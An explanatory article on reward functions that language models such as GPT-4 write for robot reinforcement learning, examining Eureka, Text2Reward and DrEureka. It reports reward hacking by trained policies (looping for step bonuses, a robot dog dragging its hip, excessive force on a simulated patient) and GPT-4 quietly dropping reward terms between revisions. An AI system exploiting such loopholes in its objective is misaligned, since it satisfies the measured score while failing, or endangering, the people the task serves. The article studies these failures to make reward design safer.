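# Loopholes and unsafe behavior rewarded by reward code that language models write

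## How reward code written by a language model becomes robot behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Robotics researchers use it to teach machines to walk, grasp and balance. They do much of this in simulation, where thousands of copies of a robot can practice at once and falls do no damage. A short program, called the reward code, scores the simulated robot's behavior at each moment. People long wrote this code by hand, but since 2023 language models have been writing it too, from a sentence or two about the task. On standard benchmarks, their code often outperforms code written by experts, but some of the resulting robots drag themselves along, throw a package they should have pushed, or stand still.

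### What training does with a reward

The simulator holds a state, which includes joint angles, speeds, the tilt of the body and the forces under the feet. The policy, the controller being trained, turns what the robot senses into an action, usually a set of motor commands. The simulator computes the next state, the reward code returns a number for that step, and the cycle repeats. A recorded run of many such steps is called a rollout. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary setup in which a policy steers 11 joints of a simulated humanoid 50 times a second, while 2,048 copies of the robot generate training data in parallel on a single laptop graphics card.

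Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. What counts is the return, the sum over the whole run:

G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s is a state, a is an action and R is the reward code. Most algorithms also give later rewards somewhat less weight. Because rewards are added up, a bonus that looks negligible at each step can outweigh the reward for finishing the task. For example, a bonus of 0.02 per step comes to 10 over 500 steps, so a policy that delays finishing to collect it outscores one that goes straight to the finish for a reward of 5.

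Most reward code computes a weighted sum of terms. A reward for walking might add points for forward speed and subtract points for abrupt motion. Subtracted terms are called penalty terms. The training algorithm receives only the total, with no information about what the reward is meant to achieve.

### The Eureka loop

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work builds on, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). The language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) receives a task description and source code from the simulator. The full description for a simulated humanoid is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". The source code shows which variables exist, and therefore what a reward could measure. The model's task is to write a Python function that returns the total reward and, separately, the value of each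 component. The prompt includes general coding advice but nothing about safety.

GPT-4 writes 16 such functions independently. Some crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains a new policy on each working function and ranks the policies by a fitness score, F, which is a separate and usually very simple measure of task performance. For a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise.

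Eureka then gives GPT-4 statistics on the best program of the batch, showing how each reward component changed during training, along with success rates and the length of the runs. Under the prompt's rules of thumb, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, and scale down a component that is much larger than the others. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of the best program, and the cycle runs for five rounds. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times per task, which makes up to 400 reward programs for one skill. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score as feedback, without the component statistics, the average result on one of the two benchmark suites fell by 28.6%.

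*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, shows one round from a run in which a robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight candidate rewards. All eight passed the check for coding errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Because the results can vary this much, the loop trains on every candidate instead of using the first one that runs.

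When the loop runs automatically, nobody watches the robot, and GPT-4 receives numbers but no picture of the movement. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that quite different failures can produce nearly the same numbers, in which case the feedback doesn't indicate what to repair.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The yardstick for that comparison was F.

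### Reward, fitness and what people want

Eureka's formal problem is to find the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R and F scores that policy on the task. An odd-looking reward is therefore not a fault if it produces a good policy. R may deliberately differ from F by giving partial credit for getting closer to the goal, because a yes-or-no score gives a policy early in training almost nothing to improve on.

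F can also be wrong, and its errors are harder to notice because F is the standard used to judge the results. The fitness score for the running humanoid measures only distance gained, not posture, strain on the joints or the likelihood of hurting a bystander. Ma and colleagues concede that such a metric "may not fully align with human intent".

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes policies that earned high rewards for bad behavior. The researchers trained 67 policies to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, and nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers, a very small panel, rated the videos and judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training had merely produced some strange policies, the team also wrote movements by hand. A humanoid that hopped while facing backward, or rocked in place, earned a comparable score, so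 the fault lies in the benchmark's reward. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

A real robot adds another step between the reward code and the behavior people want. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up to Eureka, defines the true objective as F measured in the real world. The search cannot measure this because it trains and scores every policy in the simulator. Running a simulation-trained policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and it can fail completely. A robot dog trained with plain Eureka did not walk at all on a real floor.

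The usual precaution is domain randomization. During training, the simulator varies its physics, such as friction, the robot's mass or the strength of its motors, so that the policy has to cope with slightly different conditions and is more likely to work in the real world. This helps when the simulator is somewhat inaccurate. It should do little about a reward function that rewards the wrong behavior, because a robot that drags a leg can get a high reward on a slippery floor as well as on a rough one.

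### Four routes to bad behavior

A robot can sometimes earn reward through a motion that nobody intended. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rewards for a simple grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward program gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned it plenty of reward, and solved the task about 5% of the time. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in four-legged robots. A robot instructed to trot may pull itself along on its front legs, with its hind legs dragging, and still earn the reward for forward motion. Such a gap in the reward is commonly called a loophole, and exploiting it is called reward hacking. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider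 "reward hacking" an unfair term because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed function.

A constraint can also be absent from the reward. Bora shows why a joint left out of the reward often moves to the end of its range. If turning the joint further in one direction keeps helping, even slightly, across its whole range, then the best position is the end of the range, where only the mechanical stop pushes back. After Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation from a human-written reward, the simulated humanoid's waist sat at its 45-degree limit on every step. Yet this policy logged a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell in fewer runs (2.8% against 5.3%). A penalty that grows with the square of the deviation brings the joint back off its stop, provided its weight is large enough to overcome the small benefit of turning.

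Some constraints are missing from the reward code because the simulator has no variable for them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts the distance to an object, which code can compute from positions, with cleanliness, which needs some other kind of evidence.

A simulator may allow behavior that is impossible or unsustainable on a physical robot. Simulated motors do not overheat unless the simulator models heat, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator bugs that let a policy do physically impossible things. Ma and colleagues observe in *DrEureka* that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors. The Eureka loop makes this worse. A candidate reward that penalizes motor torque tends to produce a gentler, slower policy, which gets a lower fitness score, so the next round starts from a program without the penalty. Repeated selection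 can therefore remove the terms that a physical robot needs.

Penalties that are too numerous or too large can make inaction the best choice. Suppose walking gains 2 points a second for progress and loses 3 for torque and abrupt motion. Standing still scores 0, which is more than −1, so a well-trained policy will stand still. A policy may also learn to stand still even when walking well would score higher. Early in training it is clumsy and incurs every penalty at once, so it may settle on not moving before it can walk well enough to score above 0. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem for self-driving cars with a heavy collision penalty. They suggest starting the penalty small and raising it to its proper weight as the driving improves.

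Fixing problems from the previous two routes makes this last one more likely. The natural fix for a twisted waist or an overworked motor is another penalty term, and each added term makes standing still a little more favorable compared with moving.

### Constraints nobody stated, and constraints nobody coded

A constraint can be left out of the prompt or lost when the language model writes the reward code, and the difference matters when fixing the problem. An unstated constraint is one that people take for granted, such as keeping a hip off the floor while walking, and so leave out of the prompt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that task descriptions usually give the goal but say little about how to reach it. The language model may add the constraint from general knowledge, or it may not. If it doesn't, comparing the code with the prompt won't reveal the omission, because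 the constraint is missing from both.

Other constraints appear in the instructions but not in the reward code. For example, a humanoid was instructed to push a package, but its reward code allowed it to throw the package instead. A careful reader could find this fault by comparing the instructions with the code.

The fitness score can also omit a stated requirement. In one of Eureka's tasks, two robot hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other. The fitness score is 1 whenever the spout is within 0.05 length units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. GPT-4 receives the full description and could well write a reward term for pouring, but pouring would not improve that program's ranking.

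### People get rewards wrong too

The fair comparison for rewards that language models write is with rewards that people write, which are often flawed. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also gave 30 experts a small grid world in which an agent should keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the expert's reward failed to encode that task. One expert ranked the agent's four possible conditions by how good each seemed, and gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues attribute most such errors to experts judging how good each moment is, while training maximizes the sum. Knox and colleagues also examined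 published reward functions for self-driving cars and could compute totals for nine of them. In seven, a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination earns more than leaving the car parked.

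## Eureka and Text2Reward: people watch the robot and correct the reward

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins its account of reward code with two systems from 2023, Eureka and Text2Reward. Both used GPT-4 and produced rewards that compared well with those of human experts. Both teams also tried a simple safeguard, in which a person watches a video of the trained robot and tells GPT-4 in ordinary words what to change.

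### What the headline figures count

Eureka matched or beat the expert's reward on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, so its 83% includes ties. Nine of the tasks come from a general robotics benchmark, with machines as different as a quadcopter and a humanoid, and Eureka matched or beat the expert on all nine. It did so on 15 of the other 20, which are for a pair of robot hands. Ma and colleagues trained every policy with settings that suit the human-written rewards, which favors the experts. But Eureka also had an advantage, because its search selected rewards by the same score used in the comparison.

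None of this measures safety. One high-scoring Eureka reward is for a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer. It improved on a bare success-or-failure reward by about 12 times as much as the expert's reward did. The reward is the sum of a term for bringing the gripper near the handle, a term for bringing both fingers near it, and e^(20d), where d is how far the drawer is open. The last term grows about sevenfold with each 0.1 increase in d. No term limits how hard or how fast the arm pulls.

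*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction and a compact description of the robot and its surroundings, sometimes with an example reward from a similar task. Unlike Eureka's prompt, this one also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward, including a penalty on the robot's actions and any constraints that the instruction implies. GPT-4 didn't always include the listed parts. Its reward for lifting a cube subtracted a little for large actions when the prompt had no example, but left that penalty out when the prompt included one.

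On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning a faucet, Text2Reward's policies matched or beat those trained on expert rewards in both success rate and learning speed. Text2Reward also taught two simulated robots six movements for which no expert reward existed, including a backflip. Xie and colleagues watched 100 rollouts of each movement and counted 94 to 100 of them as successes. They also ran policies on a real Franka Panda arm, which picked up a cube and stacked one cube on another. They show this in images and video but report no success rate.

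These figures don't measure safety either. A reward can even do better in such a comparison by dropping a requirement. On the task of opening a cabinet door, one of GPT-4's rewards outperformed the expert's. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's reward leaving out a stage that requires the robot to bring the door to rest at the end, which makes the task easier to learn.

### Five rewards for a running humanoid

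Ma and colleagues tested human feedback on the simulated humanoid whose task was to run as fast as possible. A person's comments replaced the automatic statistics, and GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round instead of 16.

The first program rewarded forward speed and subtracted points for energy use, joints at their limits and falling. The humanoid learned to move forward in squat jumps. The person described this and asked for running. GPT-4 added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The legs then alternated, but the torso was very low and the gait looked like a duck walk. In the third program, GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, penalized a low one and rewarded height, and the humanoid hopped on one foot.

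The fourth program penalized uneven use of the legs and fast rotation, but GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for it back, and the fifth program restored it. GPT-4 had also dropped the reward for height, but nobody asked for that back, and it stayed out.

Ma and colleagues compared the human-guided reward with the best reward from the automatic search, which produced a forward speed of 7.53. The human-guided reward produced 5.58, about 26% less. Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched one video of each policy, in random order, and fifteen preferred the human-guided gait. If the students had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence about those two videos, but the students only said which they preferred. Ma and colleagues themselves judged the new gait to be safer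 and more stable.

Eureka interprets the lower speed as a trade for stability. That may be right, but the automatic reward was the best of up to 400 programs, while the human-guided one was the last of five written. Some of the lost speed may come from the smaller search.

The fourth comment in the published dialogue was about the program, not the robot's movement, so the person must have been following GPT-4's code or its explanations as well as the video. The penalty for having both feet off the ground probably never worked. The order in which the simulator code lists its measurements suggests that the two entries this penalty reads are joint forces, not the foot sensors, which come later in the list. The penalty applies only when an entry is exactly zero, which a joint force rarely is. The person saw the hopping and GPT-4 added new penalties against it, but the faulty line stayed in every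 later version.

### Stacking a cube and lying down

Text2Reward's main feedback experiment used a task that GPT-4 could not reliably solve in one attempt. The task is finished when cube A rests on cube B and the robot arm's gripper has let go. GPT-4's first program encoded this condition correctly and gave 5 points per step for a finished stack. But it also gave up to 3 points per step for holding the cube in the right place, with one point each for being near the cube, gripping it and having it at the target. The robot stacked the cube and then never let go, possibly because a clumsy release that knocked the cube off would cut those 3 points to 1 or less.

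The first comment said the robot should release the cube. After GPT-4 revised the reward, the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The second comment asked for a "denser reward", meaning more partial credit along the way. After these two rounds, success had risen from 0 to almost 100%.

The rise to almost 100% came only from initial programs written with an example in the prompt. Xie and colleagues tried three of these and three written without an example. Feedback helped the second group less, so a poor first reward limits how much feedback can fix. Xie and colleagues also gave the feedback themselves. They used only the video and the learning curve, as an ordinary user would, but they asked for a denser reward, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to do.

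In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to write a reward that makes a simulated four-legged robot lie down, but the instruction didn't specify which way up. The robot lay down in an orientation the user didn't want, and the user replied that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up". This feedback was hardly clearer than the instruction, but GPT-4 rewrote the reward and the new policy did what the user wanted. Xie and colleagues had counted 98% of rollouts on this task as successes when GPT-4 received no feedback, which suggests that either orientation could count as a success.

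They also describe a hypothetical case more closely related to safety. A user asks a robot to open a cabinet and doesn't mention the handle. The robot may pull on the edge of the door, which opens the cabinet but is more likely to damage the door and the robot. A viewer could easily spot the problem and state the missing constraint in a comment such as "use the door handles".

### Code that runs

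Xie and colleagues also checked 200 reward programs by hand, before GPT-4 had received any error messages about them.

| What they found | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Used a variable that belongs to another object | 6% | 4% |
| Invented a variable that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
| Syntax error or mismatched array sizes | 3% | 3% |
| Imported the wrong software package | 1% | 1% |
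| Ran without error | 87% | 90% |

Most of these faults are easy to repair because the program crashes and an error message shows where. When Xie and colleagues passed these messages back to GPT-4, the error rate fell from about 10% to near zero.

They label the last row "correct", but the label only means that the program ran. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* sets a higher standard: the code should also accurately reflect what the person meant, which the check didn't cover. The first cube-stacking reward and Eureka's misdirected foot penalty both ran without error. Neither team reports how often a program that runs rewards the wrong thing, which is the more important number for safety.

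### What a viewer can and cannot see

Watching works well for faults in the visible shape of a movement. Anyone can see a squat jump, a duck walk or a gripper that stays closed, and can describe it without knowing how to program. A simple fitness score may not reflect these faults. The humanoid's score, for example, can be as high for a series of fast hops as for a run. A viewer can also notice a constraint that nobody had thought of, because recognizing a bad way to open a cabinet is easier than listing every bad way in advance.

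Forces are much harder to judge from video. The simulator code that GPT-4 received for the humanoid includes the forces at the joints and under the feet, but an ordinary video shows neither. A motor working near its limit can produce the same movement as one working well below it. The simulated robot that pressed far too hard on a patient's arm might appear on video to be only touching the arm. Heat is even harder to judge, because a simulator that doesn't model it has no temperatures to show the viewer.

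None of the three versions of Text2Reward's cube-stacking reward contains a term for force or for the size of the robot's actions, although the prompt lists an action penalty among the usual parts of a reward. People commented on letting go of the cube and on reliability, which were the problems they could see on screen. Once the robot stacked the cube smoothly, viewers had no reason to ask for further changes.

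A viewer can also miss rare failures. Bora's two humanoid policies, one with a twisted waist and one without, both fell in only a few percent of runs. A viewer would probably notice the twisted waist in a single clip, but could not tell from one clip of each policy which one falls more often.

Part of this gap looks easy to close. The simulator already computes joint and contact forces, so it could display their peak values next to the video, along with the number of falls over many runs. Text2Reward's users saw only the video and a learning curve.

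### What one reward costs

Training takes most of the computing time. Ma and colleagues ran five automatic Eureka searches per task, each taking less than a day on a machine with eight A100 data-center graphics processors. The human-guided version needed only five trained policies and four short comments, but a person had to come back after each round of training.

Text2Reward trained on cloud machines with a single, smaller graphics processor. Training one policy took about half an hour on the simpler tasks and up to 10 hours on the harder ones. Two rounds of feedback require three training runs, so a corrected reward took roughly 1.5 to 30 hours, plus perhaps a few minutes of a person's attention. Xie and colleagues suggest checking what the code means before training. This would save computing time and might catch faults that no video shows.

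### What later systems kept

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) gave human viewers a larger role. They argue that writing a good fitness score is about as hard as writing a good reward, so their system uses people's preferences instead of a fitness formula. In each round, ten people each compared 20 pairs of 30-to-40-second clips and ticked boxes for what was good and what needed work. A chess rating system turned their choices into scores, and GPT-4 then changed or combined the better rewards.

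Hazra and colleagues tested this on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door. They also ran Eureka's loop with human feedback and with automatic feedback, training 16 policies per round each time. On all three tasks, new viewers rated the human-guided Eureka policy above the automatic one. The rating gaps correspond to the human-guided policy winning roughly 61% to 67% of direct comparisons. The human-guided policies also scored higher on hand-written fitness measures, which for the humanoid meant running fast without falling. So human feedback need not reduce performance when the search is equally large, although Hazra and colleagues ran each experiment only twice.

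This method requires a lot of computation. Seven rounds of training took one to two weeks on 16 A100 processors, while the ten viewers together spent less than five hours per round watching clips. They still judged only the simulated behavior that the clips showed.

Other systems kept the written comments but replaced the person who wrote them. Ma and colleagues had already proposed that a vision-language model, which accepts video as well as text, could watch the robot. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) does this for simulated bodies with muscles. The model receives the video, the reward terms and their weights, and writes the feedback that a language model uses to revise the code. CARD, a system described in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, refines reward code using feedback on recorded trajectories, without training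 a new policy for each revision. That removes most of the waiting, but a revision can go through before anyone has seen how a robot behaves under it.

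## DrEureka's robot dog, trained with and without a safety instruction

In the Eureka and Text2Reward experiments, people corrected a reward after watching the robot. In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues instead put a request for safe motion in the prompt, before GPT-4 had written any code. They tested this safety instruction by training a robot dog with and without it and running both versions on a real floor.

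### One task, two prompts

The robot was a Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped with 12 motorized joints. The policy received the joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and its own past observations and actions, but no camera images. Its task was to run forward on flat ground at 2 meters per second, which Ma and colleagues chose as a compromise between difficulty and safety. They tested the real robot on a 5-meter track in the lab, measuring its forward speed and the distance it covered.

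The bare prompt contained the simulator's source code and one sentence about the task, which was to run forward "with a velocity of exactly 2.0 m/s". The other prompt added the safety instruction, in which Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 that the policy would train in simulation and then run in the real world, so it should be as steady and stable as possible and change its motor commands as little as possible from step to step. They also specified that the torso should stay near a height of 0.34 meters, the body should stay level, and the legs should move smoothly and keep away from their joint limits.

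In both cases, Eureka's usual search followed. The fitness score that ranked the programs was

F = exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25)

for each step, added up over the run. Here v is the forward speed in meters per second and exp(x) means e to the power x. The score is 1 at exactly 2 m/s and drops toward 0 on either side. Speed is the only thing it measures.

### The two rewards

Without the safety instruction, the search ended with a sum of three terms:

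R = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| − 0.25 |ω|

The first term gives up to 1 point per step for the right speed. The second subtracts points when the motor commands, a, change abruptly from one step to the next. The third subtracts points when the body rotates, where ω is its rotation speed in radians per second. GPT-4 added both penalties without being asked.

With the safety instruction, the search ended with a product of five factors:

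R = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 |z − 0.34|) × exp(−5 |g − g₀|) × L × exp(−0.1 |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|)

Here z is the height of the torso, g is the direction of gravity as seen from the body, and g₀ is what g would be if the body were level. L is 1 while every joint is inside its permitted range and 0 otherwise. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so a perfect step earns 1 point and any fault lowers the reward. A body tilted by 10 degrees earns about 42% of what it would earn when level. A single joint outside its range reduces the reward for that step to 0, regardless of the other factors.

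Neither reward has a term for motor torque, or for touching the ground with something other than a foot.

### What the robots did

In simulation, the policy trained without the safety instruction was faster, at 1.83 m/s compared with 1.70 m/s for the policy trained with it. On the real track, the policy without the instruction averaged 0.0 m/s and the one with it averaged 1.21 m/s. Neither policy had trained with domain randomization, so that can't explain the difference.

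The faster robot had learned to run in simulation with three of its feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real floor, it fell on its face at the starting line. Ma and colleagues blame the reward. They say its only provision for safety was a generic smoothing term, which doesn't rule out awkward motion. They also say the gait exploited the simulation, but they don't trace exactly why the robot fell. Friction is one plausible cause, because a gait that slides on a hip and three feet depends heavily on how those parts grip the floor, and simulators model sliding contact only roughly.

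The robot trained with the safety instruction was still 29% slower in the real world than in simulation. It didn't always finish the 5-meter track, covering 4.17 meters on average. Domain randomization later raised its average real-world speed to 1.66 m/s.

### Why a speed score prefers the dragging gait

An illustrative calculation shows how the fitness score and the five-factor reward would rank the two gaits. Ma and colleagues report the speeds but not the torso heights, so the table assumes that the dragging robot carries its torso 0.15 meters too low and that neither robot has any other fault.

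| | Dragging gait | Upright gait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in simulation | 1.83 m/s | 1.70 m/s |
| Torso height (assumed) | 0.19 m | 0.34 m |
| Fitness score per step | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Speed factor in the five-factor reward | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Height factor in the five-factor reward | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Five-factor reward per step | 0.40 | 0.74 |

The dragging gait's fitness score is 28% higher, so a search choosing between the two gaits by that score would keep it. The five-factor reward is much higher for the upright gait. The assumed height hardly affects this result, because a torso only 2.6 centimeters too low would cancel the advantage in speed.

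The upright gait scores higher in this example because the reward includes a term for height. Multiplying the speed and height factors matters less. If GPT-4 had added them instead, the upright gait would still score higher, by 1.74 to 1.32.

The three-term reward does not penalize a low torso, and its rotation penalty, which looks like a safety term, may even have favored the dragging gait. The speed term differs by only 0.03 between 1.83 and 1.70 m/s, and rotating the body about 7 degrees per second faster lowers the reward by the same amount. A robot with its hip on the ground may well rock less than one that bounces on four feet, and so be penalized less.

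The two gaits never competed, because each prompt had its own search. Both searches measured fitness only by speed, so the safety instruction changed which programs GPT-4 wrote but not how they were ranked. If nearly all the programs written with the instruction contained terms for height and posture, picking the fastest robot was much less dangerous.

The comparison doesn't show why the three-term reward has no height term. GPT-4 may never have thought of one, or it may have written several programs with height terms, which lost to ones that made the robot faster. Ma and colleagues published only the final reward, so we can't tell which happened. A better prompt or model could fix the first problem, but the second calls for a better fitness score.

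### The case for asking in the prompt

An alternative is to let Eureka finish and then add safety terms to the reward by hand. Ma and colleagues object that someone has to define those terms, and that adding them late ignores how they interact with the rest of the reward. An oversized term may also make the robot too cautious. They hypothesize that GPT-4 will balance the terms better if it writes them all together.

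The search procedure gives this idea some support. When the safety terms are present from the start, every training run tests them together with the speed term, and GPT-4 can shrink a term that is limiting the robot's performance before the next round. A person who adds a penalty at the end has to repeat the testing and adjustment.

But the experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because it compares training with and without a safety instruction, and nobody added a height penalty to the three-term reward. In the example above, a penalty of a little over 0.2 points per meter of height error would have made the upright gait score higher, ignoring the other penalties. Adding it would have required knowing the right torso height, but so did writing the prompt. In later tests on a simulated robot arm, the benefit of added penalties depended on the task.

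The reward GPT-4 wrote, which multiplies its factors together, can also make a robot too cautious. Standing level and still earns exp(−2), or about 0.14 points per step. A robot running at exactly 2 m/s would earn more by stopping if its other four factors multiplied to less than that. For a later task, in which the robot dog walks on a yoga ball, Ma and colleagues helped set the balance by telling GPT-4 to keep the safety terms small and suggesting a scale for the torque penalty.

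Defining safety terms by hand may also be less work than the argument implies. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, found that a single handwritten safety reward served all of its real-robot tasks. The reward penalizes large actions, sudden changes of action, collisions and excessive force. Neither of GPT-4's rewards for the robot dog penalizes collisions or excessive force, and a collision penalty that covered the hip would have addressed the dragging directly. However, *SLAC* uses its safety reward at an earlier stage, while the simulated robot is exploring what it can do and has no particular task. Its success is therefore little evidence of how such terms interact with a task reward, which was the other half of Ma and colleagues' objection.

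The weights of the reward terms also don't have to be fixed in advance. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a method that adjusts them during training according to how close the robot is to breaking a constraint. The method worked in experiments that included learning on a physical quadruped. People still have to choose the constraints and their thresholds, but neither they nor a language model has to guess how much each one should count.

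### What GPT-4 supplied and what it translated

Human engineers had already written a reward for the robot dog, a sum of 12 terms. Comparing it with GPT-4's two rewards gives a fair idea of where each constraint came from.

| Term in the human-written reward | Named in the safety instruction? | In GPT-4's reward with the instruction? | In GPT-4's reward without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | In the task sentence | Yes | Yes |
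| Turning speed | No | No | Yes, as part of rotation |
| Vertical speed of the body | No | No | No |
| Rocking of the body | Only as "steady" | No | Yes, as part of rotation |
| Torso height | Yes, with the number | Yes | No |
| Torso tilt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collisions | No | No | No |
| Joint limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motor torque | No | No | No |
| Joint acceleration | Only as "smoothly" | No | No |
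| Abrupt commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time the feet spend in the air | No | No | No |

Each factor in the five-factor reward corresponds to something Ma and colleagues had specified. They named the constraints and, for the torso, also gave the number. The final version contains no constraint that GPT-4 added on its own. Without the instruction, GPT-4 did add two, for smoothness and rotation, but neither would have kept the hip off the floor.

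GPT-4 mostly translated the constraints into code. It had to find the right variables in the simulator code, turn phrases such as "perpendicular to gravity" into working formulas, and choose how much weight to give each factor. This was useful because a user who knows how a robot dog should stand may not know how to express that in code.

GPT-4 also chose a better shape for the speed term. Ma and colleagues trained policies on the five-factor reward and on the human-written one, with the same domain randomization for both. The human reward worked well only when the target speed started low and rose gradually during training. With a fixed target of 2 m/s, the robot made little progress. The formulas suggest this is because a robot moving at 0.5 m/s gets about 0.0001 of the maximum from the human speed term, so going slightly faster makes almost no difference to its reward. GPT-4's speed factor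 is 0.22 at that speed and rises steadily, so a robot that still walks badly gets more reward for small gains in speed.

The human reward is much better protected against dragging, though. With the same assumed heights as before, the dragging gait gains about 0.004 points per step for its extra speed and loses 0.0135 for its low torso. If the hip counts as a colliding part, the gait loses another 0.02, which is as much as the robot can get for perfect speed. The reward also gives points for time the feet spend in the air, which dragged feet don't get.

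The fitness score uses the same formula as the speed term in the engineers' reward, apart from the weight. The search therefore scored robots on only one of the 12 criteria in that reward. The other 11 had to come from the prompt or from GPT-4.

The human-written reward was publicly available, but the results make it unlikely that GPT-4 simply reproduced a memorized copy. Its formulas look quite different, and a model that had memorized the original would probably have included torso height without being told to, although the search might have discarded that term. Some later systems openly copy existing rewards. The coding agent in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) trained a quadruped with reward terms that it found in public reference code, adapted and tuned. Copying has a safety advantage, because a copied reward can include constraints that nobody remembered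 to put in the prompt.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) divides the work differently and makes the human contribution explicit. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the form of each constraint but leave the numbers blank. The system fills in the numbers from recordings of expert motion and discards any constraint that the expert motion systematically violates. People therefore have to provide good recordings instead of entering values such as torso height themselves. The method has so far run only in simulation.

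### How much the comparison can show

On the project page for *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* (2024), Ma, Liang and colleagues call the safety instruction "critical" for producing rewards safe enough to use on a real robot. For this robot and task, the difference between 0.0 and 1.21 m/s is striking and hard to attribute to measurement noise.

Chance could have affected the result earlier, when GPT-4 wrote the rewards. The reported averages cover repeated trials and three training runs, but all the runs for a given prompt used the same final reward. If Ma and colleagues had repeated the whole search with the bare prompt, GPT-4 might have produced a reward with a height term, or one with a different fault. Rewards written from a single prompt can vary widely, as they did for the button-pressing robot arm. With only one final reward per prompt, the experiment can't show how often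 the instruction helps.

The instruction also changed several things at once. It mentioned the real world, asked for steadiness in general and listed specific constraints, one of them with a number. The formulas give a better indication of which part mattered than a guess would.

They point to torso height and tilt, the two constraints that penalize dragging a hip. A vaguer request to "be safe" might have produced little more than another smoothing term, but the experiment didn't test such a prompt.

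Ma and colleagues also didn't test the three-term reward with domain randomization, though they tested the five-factor reward both with and without it. Varying friction during training might have made the dragging gait sturdy enough to move the robot along a real floor, or might have made it earn less reward than other gaits.

The real-world test measured whether the robot ran, how far and how fast. The team reports no motor torques, temperatures or impact forces for this comparison. A robot can run the full 5 meters and still wear out its motors, and the five-factor reward doesn't directly discourage that.

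### Later variations

In *MimicAgent*, Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka on the Unitree Go2, a similar robot dog. They hand-wrote a separate fitness score for each skill to give Eureka a better chance. Fifty-seven people rated how well videos of the trained robots matched a written description. Eureka's trot scored 2.6 out of 5, while a trot trained to imitate a motion sketched by a language model scored 4.4. Nayak and colleagues argue that longer training couldn't have helped Eureka where the reward failed to capture the intended behavior.

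This only weakly supports the view that the robot dog's trouble in 2024 was more than bad luck. The viewers rated resemblance to a description, not safety, and their ratings of Eureka's trot varied widely. Nayak and colleagues call Eureka's policies "not deployable as trained", but they say so while explaining why they left a preparation stage for real hardware out of a cost comparison. They don't report any falls on a real floor, and they didn't compare prompts with and without a safety instruction.

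*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of a prompt's wording. In it, a language model writes a program that labels each state of a simulated robot as safe or unsafe. The prompt describes the safety rule and includes an instruction to be more conservative than the rule, so that states close to danger also count as unsafe. The robot then learns from recorded data that contain few accidents or none.

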